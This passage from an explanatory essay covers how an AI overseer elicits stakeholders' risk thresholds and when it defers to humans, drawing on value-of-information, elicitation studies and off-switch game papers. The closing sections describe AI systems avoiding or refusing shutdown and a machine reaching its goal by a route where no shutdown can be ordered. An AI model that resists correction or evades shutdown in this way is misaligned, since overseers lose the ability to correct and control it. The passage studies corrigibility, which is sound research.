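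Allowing payments reduces the largest regret to zero. The painting goes to whoever values it more, and a spouse who cares a lot and receives it pays just enough to remove any incentive to lie. An overseer could use a similar method, in which a group that changes the decision pays what the change costs everyone else. Suppose intervention is worth $15,000 to the people who hold A and would cost those who hold B $20,000. If both groups reported honestly, the overseer would not intervene. If A's group claimed $25,000, the overseer would intervene and charge the group $20,000 for something it values at $15,000.

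Companies that share a factory could show how strongly they prefer a threshold by bidding for it or by destroying something valuable. A hospital could hardly ask its patients to do either to set a screening threshold. Payments also require everyone's losses to be measured in money, so the people who can afford to pay the most to avoid a harm have the most influence over the threshold.

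## When to ask stakeholders before deciding

An overseer who doesn't know whether stakeholders hold A or B can intervene, leave the process alone, or ask them first, and can compare all three options by expected loss. Suppose A and B have equal weight, C + M = 1, and the forecast is 0.3. Without asking, either action has an expected loss of 0.21. An overseer who first learns which hypothesis is true will intervene under A, with an expected loss of 0.07, and leave the process alone under B, with an expected loss of 0.15. The average is 0.11, so learning the answer reduces the expected loss by 0.10.

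Health economists call this the expected value of perfect information, which *Value of information analysis in telehealth for chronic heart failure management* defines as the pay-off with perfect information minus the pay-off with current information. For two hypotheses with weights w_A and w_B, and a forecast inside the threshold band, it comes to

value of asking = the smaller of w_A(p − 0.1) and w_B(0.5 − p).

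At a forecast of 0.2, the stakeholders' answer is worth 0.05, which is the expected regret from not intervening. At 0.4, it is also worth 0.05, which is the expected regret from intervening. At a forecast of 0.05, the answer is worth nothing because both hypotheses favour leaving the process alone. The overseer would learn something about the stakeholders but would do the same thing either way.

*Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for AI agents that can question their users. The agent asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, and stops when no question's value exceeds that burden. A more common approach is to keep asking until uncertainty about what the user wants falls below a set level. At a forecast of 0.05, that would mean asking questions whose answers cannot change the decision. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information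 Reasoning* (2026) tested a value-based method on planning household tasks. The method satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked a fifth as many.

The choice of utility scale also affects whether to ask, because the loss from asking must be measured on the same scale as the other losses. The answer at 0.3 is worth a fifth of a needless intervention if C is 1 under both hypotheses, and a ninth of a missed harm if M is 1. An overseer who uses minimax regret can see the benefit without weights, because a reliable answer lowers the largest regret from 0.20 to zero.

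### Delay, attention and repeated use

Harm may occur while the overseer waits for an answer. Suppose the process keeps running and a share d of the risk falls in that time. If A is true, the overseer should have intervened at once, and waiting adds an expected loss of 0.9 × d × p. If B is true, waiting adds no loss, because the overseer would have let the process run anyway. With equal weights on A and B, waiting adds an average expected loss of 0.45 × d × p.

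| Forecast | Best action without asking | Value of an immediate answer | Value if a quarter of the risk comes first | Asking is worthwhile if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Do not intervene | 0.05 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 0.3 | Either | 0.10 | 0.066 | 74% |
| 0.4 | Intervene | 0.05 | 0.005 | 28% |

An immediate answer is worth the same at 0.2 and at 0.4, but delay does much more damage at 0.4. At 0.4, the overseer would otherwise have intervened immediately, so waiting for an answer gives up that protection, whereas at 0.2 the process would have kept running anyway.

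Pausing the process removes this danger but causes a loss of its own. If that loss averages 0.06, a fifth of the loss from the average needless intervention, then asking at a forecast of 0.3 still has a net benefit of 0.04. At 0.4 the overseer should skip the question and intervene. The overseer can also act first and let stakeholders correct the decision. In the experiments on household tasks and ambiguous questions, asking first was not always efficient under the value-based method when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. An overseer who can easily restart a factory might stop it now and ask later.

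Questions also use up people's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies an agent whose tasks all depend on the same person for help. The agent can search for missing information itself, leaving the person free to help with other tasks, and it can continue independent work while it waits for a reply. The decision to ask should therefore take into account what else the person could have answered in that time.

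An overseer can use one answer many times. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) shows that if an answer brings the same gain in every relevant future task, asking is worthwhile when the expected number of such tasks exceeds the cost of asking divided by the gain per task. Suppose a survey costs 2 on the scale where C + M = 1. If every case has a forecast of 0.3, the survey breaks even after 20 cases. If only one case in ten has that forecast and the rest have a forecast of 0.05, it breaks even after 200 cases.

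### Ways of asking

A standard gamble is the medical form of the gamble questions in Boutilier's elicitation model. As *Patient preferences for drug therapy in inflammatory arthritis* describes it, the gamble either restores full health or kills the patient immediately. The interviewer changes the chance of death until the patient finds the gamble as good as staying in a given state of health. The chance of death at that point measures how bad the state is, on a scale where full health is 0 and death is 1.

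Calculating a threshold requires asking about several gambles. Suppose a patient would accept a 5% chance of death to escape the effects of a needless operation, 60% to escape a cancer that doctors found late, and 15% to escape one that they found and treated in time. C is then 0.05, M is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, and the threshold is 0.10, as under hypothesis A. A time trade-off works similarly but offers a shorter life in full health instead of a gamble, so it leaves out how people feel about taking risks.

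The probabilistic threshold technique varies one risk, holding everything else fixed, until the respondent switches to the other option. Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues (2024), in *Different diseases, different needs*, used it to ask 85 people to choose between gene therapy and current care for rare inherited diseases. The respondents were patients and, for one severe childhood disease, parents. Someone who would take the therapy at a 5% risk of severe side effects but refuse it at 10% has a risk tolerance of 5–10%. Groups with worse diseases tended to tolerate more risk, although only eight respondents were parents.

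An overseer can narrow down stakeholders' threshold by asking about different values of the risk p. If they want intervention at 0.2 but not at 0.1, their threshold is between those values, and nobody has to estimate C or M. When the forecast is 0.3, the overseer can ask whether they would want intervention at a 30% risk. One reliable answer is enough to decide this case, but the threshold could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 if they say yes, or from 0.3 to 0.5 if they say no.

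Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2010), in *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, criticise standard gambles and time trade-offs as slow, hard to understand and liable to give biased estimates. They propose instead asking doctors to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret each of two errors: failing to give a treatment that turned out to be necessary, and giving one that turned out to be unnecessary. Answers of 60 and 30 mean that M is twice C, so the threshold is 33%.

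Asking the doctor how they would feel about each error is the quickest way to get a ratio, but it measures only how the doctor expects to feel. The doctor might feel worse about an error that colleagues would notice, even if patients would mind the other error more. An overseer acting for patients should therefore ask the patients.

In pairwise comparisons, people choose between two options that differ in several ways, and their choices show how much weight they give each feature. The method suits problems with more than two kinds of loss. *Patient Preferences to Assess Value IN Gene Therapies* lists nine promising elicitation methods and notes a lack of guidance on when to use each. The number of outcomes at stake is one reasonable basis for choosing. With only C and M, one question about the risk would be enough, so asking for forty comparisons makes little sense.

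### Eliciting values for heart transplants

Allocating donor hearts involves more outcomes. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, chose six, including the years of life gained per heart, survival on the waiting list, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and how far each heart travels. Earlier studies often asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues think this confuses means with ends, so they asked people to compare the results of whole allocation systems. In one sample question, the second system would prevent 692 more deaths on the waiting list each year but result in 95 fewer transplants.

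They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, and prove that without some structure like this, the number of questions could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Their algorithm finds the weights in two phases.

- The first phase keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far. It offers two systems that are equally good under the weights at the centre of this set, so either answer cuts away a large part of it. This phase asks at most 30 questions.
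- The second phase starts from a list of millions of possible outcome profiles and removes those that the earlier answers rule out. The respondent ranks a small random sample through further comparisons, and the algorithm discards every profile that the ranking shows cannot be the best. It repeats this until few remain. The profiles are scaled so that a person's favourite has the same proportions as their weights, so finding the favourite reveals the weights.

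The first phase is fast but can stall before the estimate is precise. The second guarantees a chosen precision if the answers contain no errors, but it needs over 100 questions for a precise estimate if it starts with no prior information. The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions across both phases (range 17 to 74). Those who gave up did so after about eight.

The estimated weights exactly predicted 75.8% of the answers to ten further random test questions, or 91.2% if near-ties counted as correct. For the 13 participants who had written explanations of their choices, the weights predicted 82.3% of answers, while language models that read the explanations predicted at most 79.2%. The average participant gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list, and 0.04 to travel distance.

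Zilberstein and colleagues used the average weights to train an allocation policy on data from early 2019, then simulated it on data from the rest of that year. They compared each policy's utility with that of an ideal policy that had advance information about which hearts and patients would arrive.

| Policy | Utility | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 0.308 | 0.66 |
| Give each heart to the patient who gains most years | 0.430 | 0.92 |
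| Optimised for the elicited weights | 0.441 | 0.95 |
| Ideal, with perfect foresight | 0.466 | 1.00 |

A simple rule that ignores five of the six outcomes achieves about nine-tenths of the improvement from 0.66 to 0.95, so knowing only that years of life mattered most would have been nearly enough. The detailed weights mainly helped disadvantaged patients. The transplant rate for people from poor communities was 66.2% under the optimised policy and 60.8% under the simple rule. The participants were members of academic communities, so the scores measure how well each policy serves their values, which patients on the waiting list may not share.

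### Questions for one decision or for many

If one or two questions could settle the immediate choice, there is little reason to ask stakeholders forty. Regan and Boutilier's query rule, for example, left most rewards unexplored because they could not affect the policy. However, Zilberstein and colleagues argue that a small regret bound for one set of options does not generally carry over to another, and that the options for allocating hearts for transplant will change with donor supply and medical practice.

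In the running example, at a forecast of 0.05, the overseer chooses between 95 needless interventions and 5 missed harms per 100 cases. Leaving the process alone has zero regret because it is the best option under both A and B, even though the overseer has no idea which is true. If the forecast rises to 0.3, the choice is between 70 needless interventions and 30 missed harms, and the largest regret increases to 0.20 per case, although the overseer knows as much about the stakeholders as before.

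Accurate weights carry over to new policies because they limit the error in the utility of every possible outcome profile. Zilberstein and colleagues show that minimax regret gives the same protection only if the overseer calculates it over all possible profiles, including ones that no current policy could produce. This requires asking stakeholders more questions, so it makes more sense for a system that people will revise for years than for a single decision.

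In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) design questions for one particular decision. They worked on housing policy in Los Angeles, where over 66,000 people were homeless and 22,769 homes had become available in a year. They keep a set of possible utility functions, without assigning them probabilities, and typically allow about ten pairwise comparisons. Their program chooses the questions that lead to the best final recommendation if the answers are as unhelpful as possible. "Best" can mean the highest worst-case utility or the lowest worst-case regret, and in their tests the two criteria led to different questions.

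Because an answer may be unhelpful, it is important to plan several questions together. In the earlier caseload of 100 cases at a forecast of 0.2 and 100 at 0.4, a fixed threshold of 0.30 limited the total regret to 10. Suppose the stakeholders' threshold could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Asking whether it is above 0.2 may not help, because if the answer is yes, the threshold could still be 0.5 and the largest regret is still 10. No single question of this kind is certain to lower the largest regret, but asking whether the threshold is above 0.2 and whether it is above 0.4 reduces it to zero.

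A worst-case overseer who considered one question at a time would therefore see no reason to ask the first. A Bayesian overseer would see a reason, because the answer might change the policy. If every threshold in the band is equally likely, asking about 0.2 is worth 1.25 on its own.

### Letting a human decide

Instead of asking about preferences and then deciding, an overseer can propose an action and let someone else approve or block it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with a robot and a human. The robot can carry out an action worth U to the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution for it. A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Compared with the better of the robot's other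 two choices, deferring gains

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The gain is never negative. The larger of U and 0 is at least as high as either of them in every case, so its average is at least as high as both E[U] and 0. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the action in the running example is to intervene. Its value relative to leaving the process alone, U, is p − t, which is 0.2 under A and −0.2 under B. With equal weights, E[U] is 0 and E[max(U, 0)] is 0.10, so deferring gains exactly what asking was worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also connect deferring to the value of information. They point out that a decision-maker can replace uncertain utilities with their average only if it has no chance to learn more before acting.

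The result depends on the human's decision responding to U. If the robot might be switched off at random, for example by a lightning strike, then waiting gives a mixture of acting and doing nothing, which is never better than choosing the better of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. For less extreme cases, they assume that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The probability that the human allows the action is

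1/(1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a higher β means a less reliable human. If β is 0.2 in the running example, the human makes the better choice 73% of the time, and deferring gains 0.046 instead of 0.10.

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) describes the game with two probabilities: that the human prefers a given action, and that the human acts rationally. If the two possible errors are equally bad, as they are at a forecast of 0.3, an overseer can decide whether to defer by comparing these probabilities. An overseer who is 90% sure of A should defer only to someone who chooses correctly more than 90% of the time, while one who is 50% sure should defer to anyone who is right more than half the time.

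When the errors are not equally costly, more numbers matter. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five are sufficient, whatever the robot's beliefs look like in detail:

- the probability that the action is good
- its average value if it is good
- its average value if it is bad
- the probability that the human chooses correctly if it is good
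- the probability that the human chooses correctly if it is bad.

Deferring to a human is better than acting directly if the expected loss prevented by blocking bad actions exceeds the expected gain forgone by blocking good ones. (The theorem and its corollary contain misprints, but this condition follows from the proof.) Even someone who misses half of the bad actions can be worth consulting if those actions are harmful enough. Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 10, and the human blocks half of the bad actions and 30% of the good ones. Blocking bad actions saves 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.50 on average, while blocking good ones forgoes 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27. Deferring is therefore worth 0.13 on average, compared with −0.10 for acting directly and 0 for switching off.

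People can also choose wrongly because they lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI system with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even when it assists a perfectly rational human. For instance, a stakeholder who holds B and wrongly believes that p is 0.6 would approve an intervention when the forecast is 0.3, unless the overseer told them the forecast. Better communication never lowers the best result the human and the system can achieve together, but the paper shows that limited communication can make the system defer less often.

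*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines asking with deferring. The human first sends the robot a list of choices, such as which of two recipes tastes better. The robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility, then acts, does nothing or defers. Deferring is always optimal if the human is rational and the robot is still uncertain, and never optimal if the human sometimes errs and the robot has no uncertainty. If the human sometimes errs and the robot is uncertain, the best choice depends on how error-prone the human is and how uncertain the robot is, as in the earlier models. When messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers even to a rational human, because it would incur the penalty for an answer it believes it already has.

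In each of 1,000 simulated cases, a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred, while robots that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes did. The first result follows from the theory, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain, but it is still a useful warning because many ordinary machine-learning models produce only a single estimate.

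Benavoli and colleagues also allow for humans who cannot compare the options. In one version, the human cannot distinguish two options whose utilities are too close, and selects both. The value of deferring is then a pair of numbers, with a small penalty for the imprecision. A cautious robot defers only if the lower number is at least as good as its best alternative, while a more optimistic robot uses the higher number instead.

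In another version, the human has several utility functions in mind, as stakeholders would if they were undecided between A and B. If the human is rational and the robot uncertain, no other choice is better than deferring under every utility function, but deferring may not be better than the others either. If the stakeholders cannot decide, the overseer still has to choose. Benavoli and colleagues expect a robot to defer more often when it has to estimate several utilities, because that is harder than estimating one. It would then consult people most often when they are least able to answer.

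## What happens when preferences are elicited badly

An overseer can apply any of these rules correctly and still act badly because the answers behind them were wrong. Even people with no reason to exaggerate make slips, lean in one direction or change their minds. The overseer may also misread their answers, or never have considered the view they hold. Some of these faults leave no trace in the overseer's own calculations. (Losses are on the scale where C + M = 1 unless stated otherwise.)

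### Random error

Suppose every stakeholder thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless intervention, so the right threshold is 0.2. The overseer asks each stakeholder for this ratio and gets noisy answers. Their natural logarithms are normally distributed around log 4 with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the answers lie between 1.5 and 11. An overseer who mistakes this noise for real disagreement and averages over it gets the following thresholds.

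| Scale | Averaged threshold |
|---|---|
| C = 1 | 0.13 |
| M = 1 | 0.29 |
| C + M = 1 | 0.24 |

Asking more people doesn't help, because the averages settle on the wrong values. With C fixed, the average M is about 6.6 instead of 4, since an answer three times too high raises the average more than one three times too low reduces it. With M fixed, the average C is too high for the same reason.

Averaging the logarithms avoids the problem. With 100 answers, this gives a threshold between 0.17 and 0.23 about 95% of the time. The median answer also works, and is the same on every scale. But both methods are right only if the spread in answers is noise. If people's preferences really differ, both ignore how much each person stands to lose.

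Rules that use a preference set can get worse as more people answer. If the overseer builds the set from the lowest and highest answers, the expected distance between them on the logarithmic scale grows from about 1.1 standard deviations with 2 answers to 3.1 with 10 and 5.0 with 100.

| Number of answers | Threshold band | Minimax-regret threshold | Worst-case threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 to 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
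| 10 | 0.05 to 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.02 to 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

All the stakeholders agree on a threshold of 0.2. After 100 answers, however, E-admissibility and maximality permit either action for most forecasts, and minimax regret gives a threshold nearly twice the correct one.

A mistaken answer to a yes-or-no question can instead eliminate the true threshold, if the overseer discards every threshold that conflicts with an answer. Suppose the same stakeholders mistakenly say that they would not want intervention at 0.3. The remaining thresholds are all above 0.3, so at a forecast of 0.28 no rule triggers intervention, and the calculated regret is zero even though the true regret is 0.08.

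When a threshold is set to meet a target failure rate, random error enters through the labelling of harms. If a judge mislabels 2% of harmful steps and 2% of harmless ones, the recorded failure rate is 0.02 + 0.96 × the true rate. The recorded rate is too high because harmless steps far outnumber harmful ones, so more of them are mislabelled. A target of 5% therefore holds true harms to about 3%. If the judge mislabels 5% of each, the mislabelled harmless steps alone use up the target, and the system has to block every harmful step to meet it.

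*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people contradict themselves on a serious moral question. Online participants were asked which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They had ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covers the 19 people in one study and 52 in another who answered at least half of the questions.

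People repeated their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about a pair of patients, but only 86% to 88% of the time for the three controversial pairs in the larger study. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer to a repeated pair. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair), so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. They were least consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal.

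Unreliable answers to close calls are a problem because these questions reveal the most about where someone's threshold lies. Regan and Boutilier's halving questions and the first phase of Zilberstein and colleagues' method both target close calls. If each answer has an 86% chance of being right, five answers in a row are all right only 47% of the time. Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises the reliability of one answer to 95%, provided the errors are independent.

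Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. Models fitted to a perfectly consistent artificial policy agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the 20-point shortfall from full agreement comes from the fitting. The models used to compare different people were also fitted to all of each person's sessions, which makes strangers look more alike than a fair comparison would.

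### Systematic bias

Collecting more answers reduces random error but not a bias that all the answers share. The patient in the previous section gave standard-gamble answers of 5% for a needless operation, 60% for a cancer found late and 15% for one treated in time, which led to a threshold of 0.10. A dread of gambling with death could make the patient understate all three.

If the dread halves every answer, C and M both halve, and the threshold is still 0.10. If it takes four percentage points off every answer, M doesn't change, because it is a difference between two answers, but C falls from 0.05 to 0.01 and the threshold falls to 0.02. A patient who refuses any risk of death to avoid a needless operation appears to have a C of zero, which implies intervening however low the forecast is. Standard gambles are therefore weakest for mild harms, which include many needless interventions.

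Time trade-offs can err in the opposite direction, because the patient gives up years at the end of life and many people care less about distant years than about near ones. If this patient expects 20 more years and discounts the future at 5% a year, they would give up 8% of those years to escape the effects of a needless operation, 71% to escape the late cancer and 23% to escape the treated cancer. Taken at face value, these answers make C 0.08 and M 0.48, which gives a threshold of 0.15. So the two methods can give thresholds of 0.02 and 0.15 for a patient whose true threshold is 0.10.

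To see what a shared bias does to each rule, suppose the stakeholders' answers always understate the ratio of M to C by half.

| | True ratios (9 and 1) | Biased ratios (4.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold band | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.67 |
| Averaging, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Minimax regret | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Worst-case loss | 0.36 | 0.45 |

At a forecast of 0.15, A and B both appear to the overseer to favour leaving the process alone, although A actually favours intervention. At 0.6, they appear to conflict, although they actually agree. Varying the weights on A and B between 0.3 and 0.7, as in the earlier robustness check, would not reveal the problem, because both hypotheses are biased. A target failure rate can be biased too. If stakeholders who would accept harm in 4% of cases say 2%, the system will intervene more often than they want in order to meet the stricter target.

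### Stated and revealed thresholds

Comparing two elicitation methods can expose a bias, although it may not show which method caused it. The tuberculosis review by de Rooij and colleagues includes a Rwandan study in which 28 health professionals gave an average threshold of 52.5%. Calculating the threshold from their own estimates of the harms gave 2.8%, or 11.9% after adding cost and regret. Replacing their estimates with probabilities from the medical literature gave 2.7%, so mistaken beliefs about the disease don't explain the gap. The gap appears when people combine several harms into one number.

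In the review's study of 242 physicians from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, the stated threshold was 25%, but the calculated thresholds were between 2.0% and 5.9%. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis*, which reports the study, notes that several national guidelines recommend laboratory confirmation before treatment. Some physicians may therefore have described a rule they follow instead of how they weigh the harms.

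Thresholds elicited through choices in hypothetical cases are different again. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues review, the threshold for treating hospital patients with HIV for tuberculosis was 3.4% for unstable patients and 79.6% for stable ones. Part of this difference is reasonable, because delay is more dangerous for an unstable patient, which makes M larger. A physician who gives one threshold "for tuberculosis" has to average over such patients somehow.

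*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* compares two methods with the same postgraduate students, who had healthcare experience. In one, they listed the harms of acting needlessly and of failing to act, then divided 100 points among them. The share of points given to the harms of needless action was the threshold. In the other, the threshold was estimated from their choices in made-up cases. For treating drug-resistant tuberculosis, a group of 19 had a threshold of 51% by points and 36% by choices. These thresholds imply that a missed case is about as bad as needless treatment in the first method, but 1.8 times as bad in the second. When a group of eight repeated the points exercise, their threshold fell from 61% to 52%.

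An overseer can also infer thresholds from recommendations, without asking anyone to state one. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) showed 58 eye specialists 50 simulated patients with high eye pressure and asked how likely they would be to recommend treatment. The specialists did not see or estimate the risk of glaucoma, which the researchers calculated from a published formula. A specialist's threshold was the calculated risk at which they were equally likely to recommend treatment or not.

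The average treatment threshold for the 56 specialists in the analysis was a 23% risk over five years. Expert opinion had suggested 15%, and a decision analysis 10%. However, the most common thresholds were between 10% and 20%. Three specialists who never recommended treatment pulled the average up, because Boland and Lehmann assigned them thresholds halfway between the highest risk in the cases and 100%.

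A threshold inferred from someone's decisions reflects both their values and their beliefs about risk. A specialist who wants to treat above 10% but thinks every risk is half its true size will start treating at a true risk of 20%. An overseer who applied that 20% threshold to accurate forecasts would treat too few patients. Correcting the specialist's beliefs would fix this, but asking about more cases would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold.

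### Answers that change over time

Someone who gives a different answer a week later may have made a mistake or changed their mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney experiment with more people and analysed 404 who completed at least three of five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time. Agreement between models of the same person from different sessions also fell slightly as the number of days between the sessions increased (a correlation of −0.12).

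Some participants relied on fewer and fewer features of the patients, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show why a person's answers changed.

The researchers also trained models on some of each person's choices and tested them on the rest. For one kind of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable. Noisy answers could explain this gap even if nobody's values changed, because they are harder to predict. Better evidence of changing values is that, in the least stable group, errors became more common the further the test questions were from the training session. This trend was clear for three of the four training sessions.

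Interviewers can observe preferences as they change. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes four participants who, while explaining their reasoning, changed their minds about whether a feature of the patient mattered. One had said that the hours a patient could work after a transplant shouldn't matter, but later used those hours as a sign of quality of life.

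Treating a change of mind as noise can leave a Bayesian overseer confident in an outdated view. Suppose stakeholders prefer A for 20 answers and then switch to B, and each answer has an 80% chance of indicating their current preference. Ten answers after the switch, an overseer who assumes preferences are fixed would typically still put odds of about 4,000 to 1 on A, and would need ten more answers to reach even odds.

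If the overseer gives each answer 90% of the weight of the one after it, the odds typically return to even after about six new answers. But the evidence can then never add up to more than ten full-weight answers, no matter how many answers people give. If the stakeholders haven't changed, this discounting wastes useful evidence.

Rules based on sets fail in other ways. If stakeholders used to want intervention at 0.2 and now reject it at 0.4, no threshold fits both answers. If an overseer keeps both the old and new views, the band can widen but never narrow. A system with a target failure rate keeps adjusting to new harms, but the target stays out of date until somebody asks about it again.

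### A wrong model of how people answer

An overseer has to assume something about how people produce their answers to learn anything from them. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether doctors choose as expected utility theory recommends. They gave 41 physicians made-up cases of leukaemia and of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The cases included figures for benefit and harm, and the instructions stated the threshold these figures implied.

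The physicians did respond to the figures. In the embolism cases, all of them would treat when the benefit was ten times the harm, but only 39% would when benefit and harm were equal. Even so, thresholds based on regret fitted their decisions slightly better than expected utility did, and a model combining the two fitted best.

The evidence against expected utility is weaker than it looks. In the embolism case with equal benefit and harm, the probability of a clot was 50%, exactly at the expected-utility threshold, so treating and withholding treatment had equal expected utility. The researchers still counted the 61% who withheld treatment as disagreeing with the theory. But if doctors do answer partly from anticipated regret, an overseer who reads their answers as a measure of patients' losses will get the wrong ratio.

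In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how badly a wrong model of human behaviour can distort the rewards a program infers. The program observes what a person does, assumes a model of how people act, and picks the rewards that make the observed behaviour most probable. Hong and colleagues prove that, when actions vary continuously, the program's squared error can exceed half of the largest possible error even if the model is almost exactly right in every situation. In their proof, the model is wrong only at the exact actions the program observed.

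A rare answer can also mislead the overseer. Suppose the overseer thinks stakeholders would choose an odd option once in a thousand times under B, but only once in a million under A. In fact, people choose it once in a thousand times under either hypothesis, because they press the wrong button. The overseer's model of A is wrong about less than 0.1% of answers. But if the odd option comes up on the first question, the overseer goes from even odds to 1,000 to 1 in favour of B, and the averaged threshold jumps from 0.30 to 0.50.

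The damage has a limit under an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further never makes that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues then prove that

expected squared error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real and assumed behaviour.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler measure from the section on averaging, and c measures how sharply the log-probability of an action curves as the rewards change. Halving the model's error halves the limit. The overseer's error can also stay small when the model's error is small. For example, if stakeholders reject intervention until the forecast is 0.05 above their true threshold because they dislike feeling responsible, the overseer's estimate is only 0.05 too high.

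Hong and colleagues tested whether a program infers people's goals better when its model of their behaviour is more accurate. They used simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated chance, and recordings of ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before reaching the landing pad. As the assumed model came closer to their real behaviour, the program's estimate of where they were trying to land improved. This is encouraging, but the program only had to estimate one number, the position of the pad, and the theory assumes that behaviour is enough to identify the right answer.

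People who are still learning what they want are harder to model. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone whose choices improve until they do about as well, on average, as always picking the single best option. Such a person may stop trying inferior options and never show how they would rank them. A program can recover the full ranking, within limits, if the person always chooses better options with predictably higher probability. But people can do that perfectly only if they already know exactly how good each option is.

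An overseer can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

In simulations, a robot inferred what a person wanted from the route they took across a grid with patches of lava. Even if the robot has the wrong list of the person's options, expected regret is zero when the best route is on both the person's list and the robot's, the person would take the same route with either list, and each list is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. The worst results came when the person lacked the best route and also had routes the robot didn't know about. Average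 regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the person lacked the best route but the robot's list included all the person's routes. In the worst cases, the person had picked the least bad of several poor routes, but that route was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that they liked long routes and lava.

To make this less likely, Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have more options rather than fewer. That doesn't always protect an overseer. Suppose a fault makes it impossible to stop a factory one night, and stakeholders who hold A say to let it run. An overseer who thinks stopping was possible will count this as evidence for B, because the overseer's list includes an option the stakeholders didn't have.

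### A missing hypothesis

Suppose the stakeholders' true threshold is 0.7, but the highest threshold in the preference set is 0.5. At a forecast of 0.55, the overseer would intervene under averaging, E-admissibility, maximality, minimax regret or the worst-case rule, and would calculate a regret of zero. The true regret is 0.15. The same can happen when the set starts too high. If the true threshold is 0.02 and the lowest threshold in the set is 0.1, the overseer would leave the process alone at a forecast of 0.08 under all five rules, with a true regret of 0.06.

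Random error tends to make a preference set too wide, and the resulting indecision at least makes the problem visible. A missing hypothesis makes the set too narrow, which looks like confidence, and the system has no reason to ask stakeholders when the listed hypotheses agree. Similarly, if the definition of failure omits a type of harm, a system with a target failure rate can report that it is meeting its target while that harm becomes more common.

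*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how errors in a machine's reward function can defeat human correction. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns what a human wants from what the human does. Carey considers the off-switch game when the machine's reward function may contain a mistake.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The human knows which value is right and can advise the machine. There is a 10% chance that a sign error makes the machine value the risky action at 2 or 54. A faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the human advises, because both values are higher than the safe action's 1. This loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game across all games, and no game can gain more than 2.

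Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help if the machine can refuse. It hears the order correctly, but its faulty rewards make continuing look better. Carey then tries several repairs:

- If the designers hard-code the machine to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve an average of 0.9.
- That protection fails if the machine can reach its goal by a route on which nobody can order a shutdown.
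- A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed machine shut itself down.
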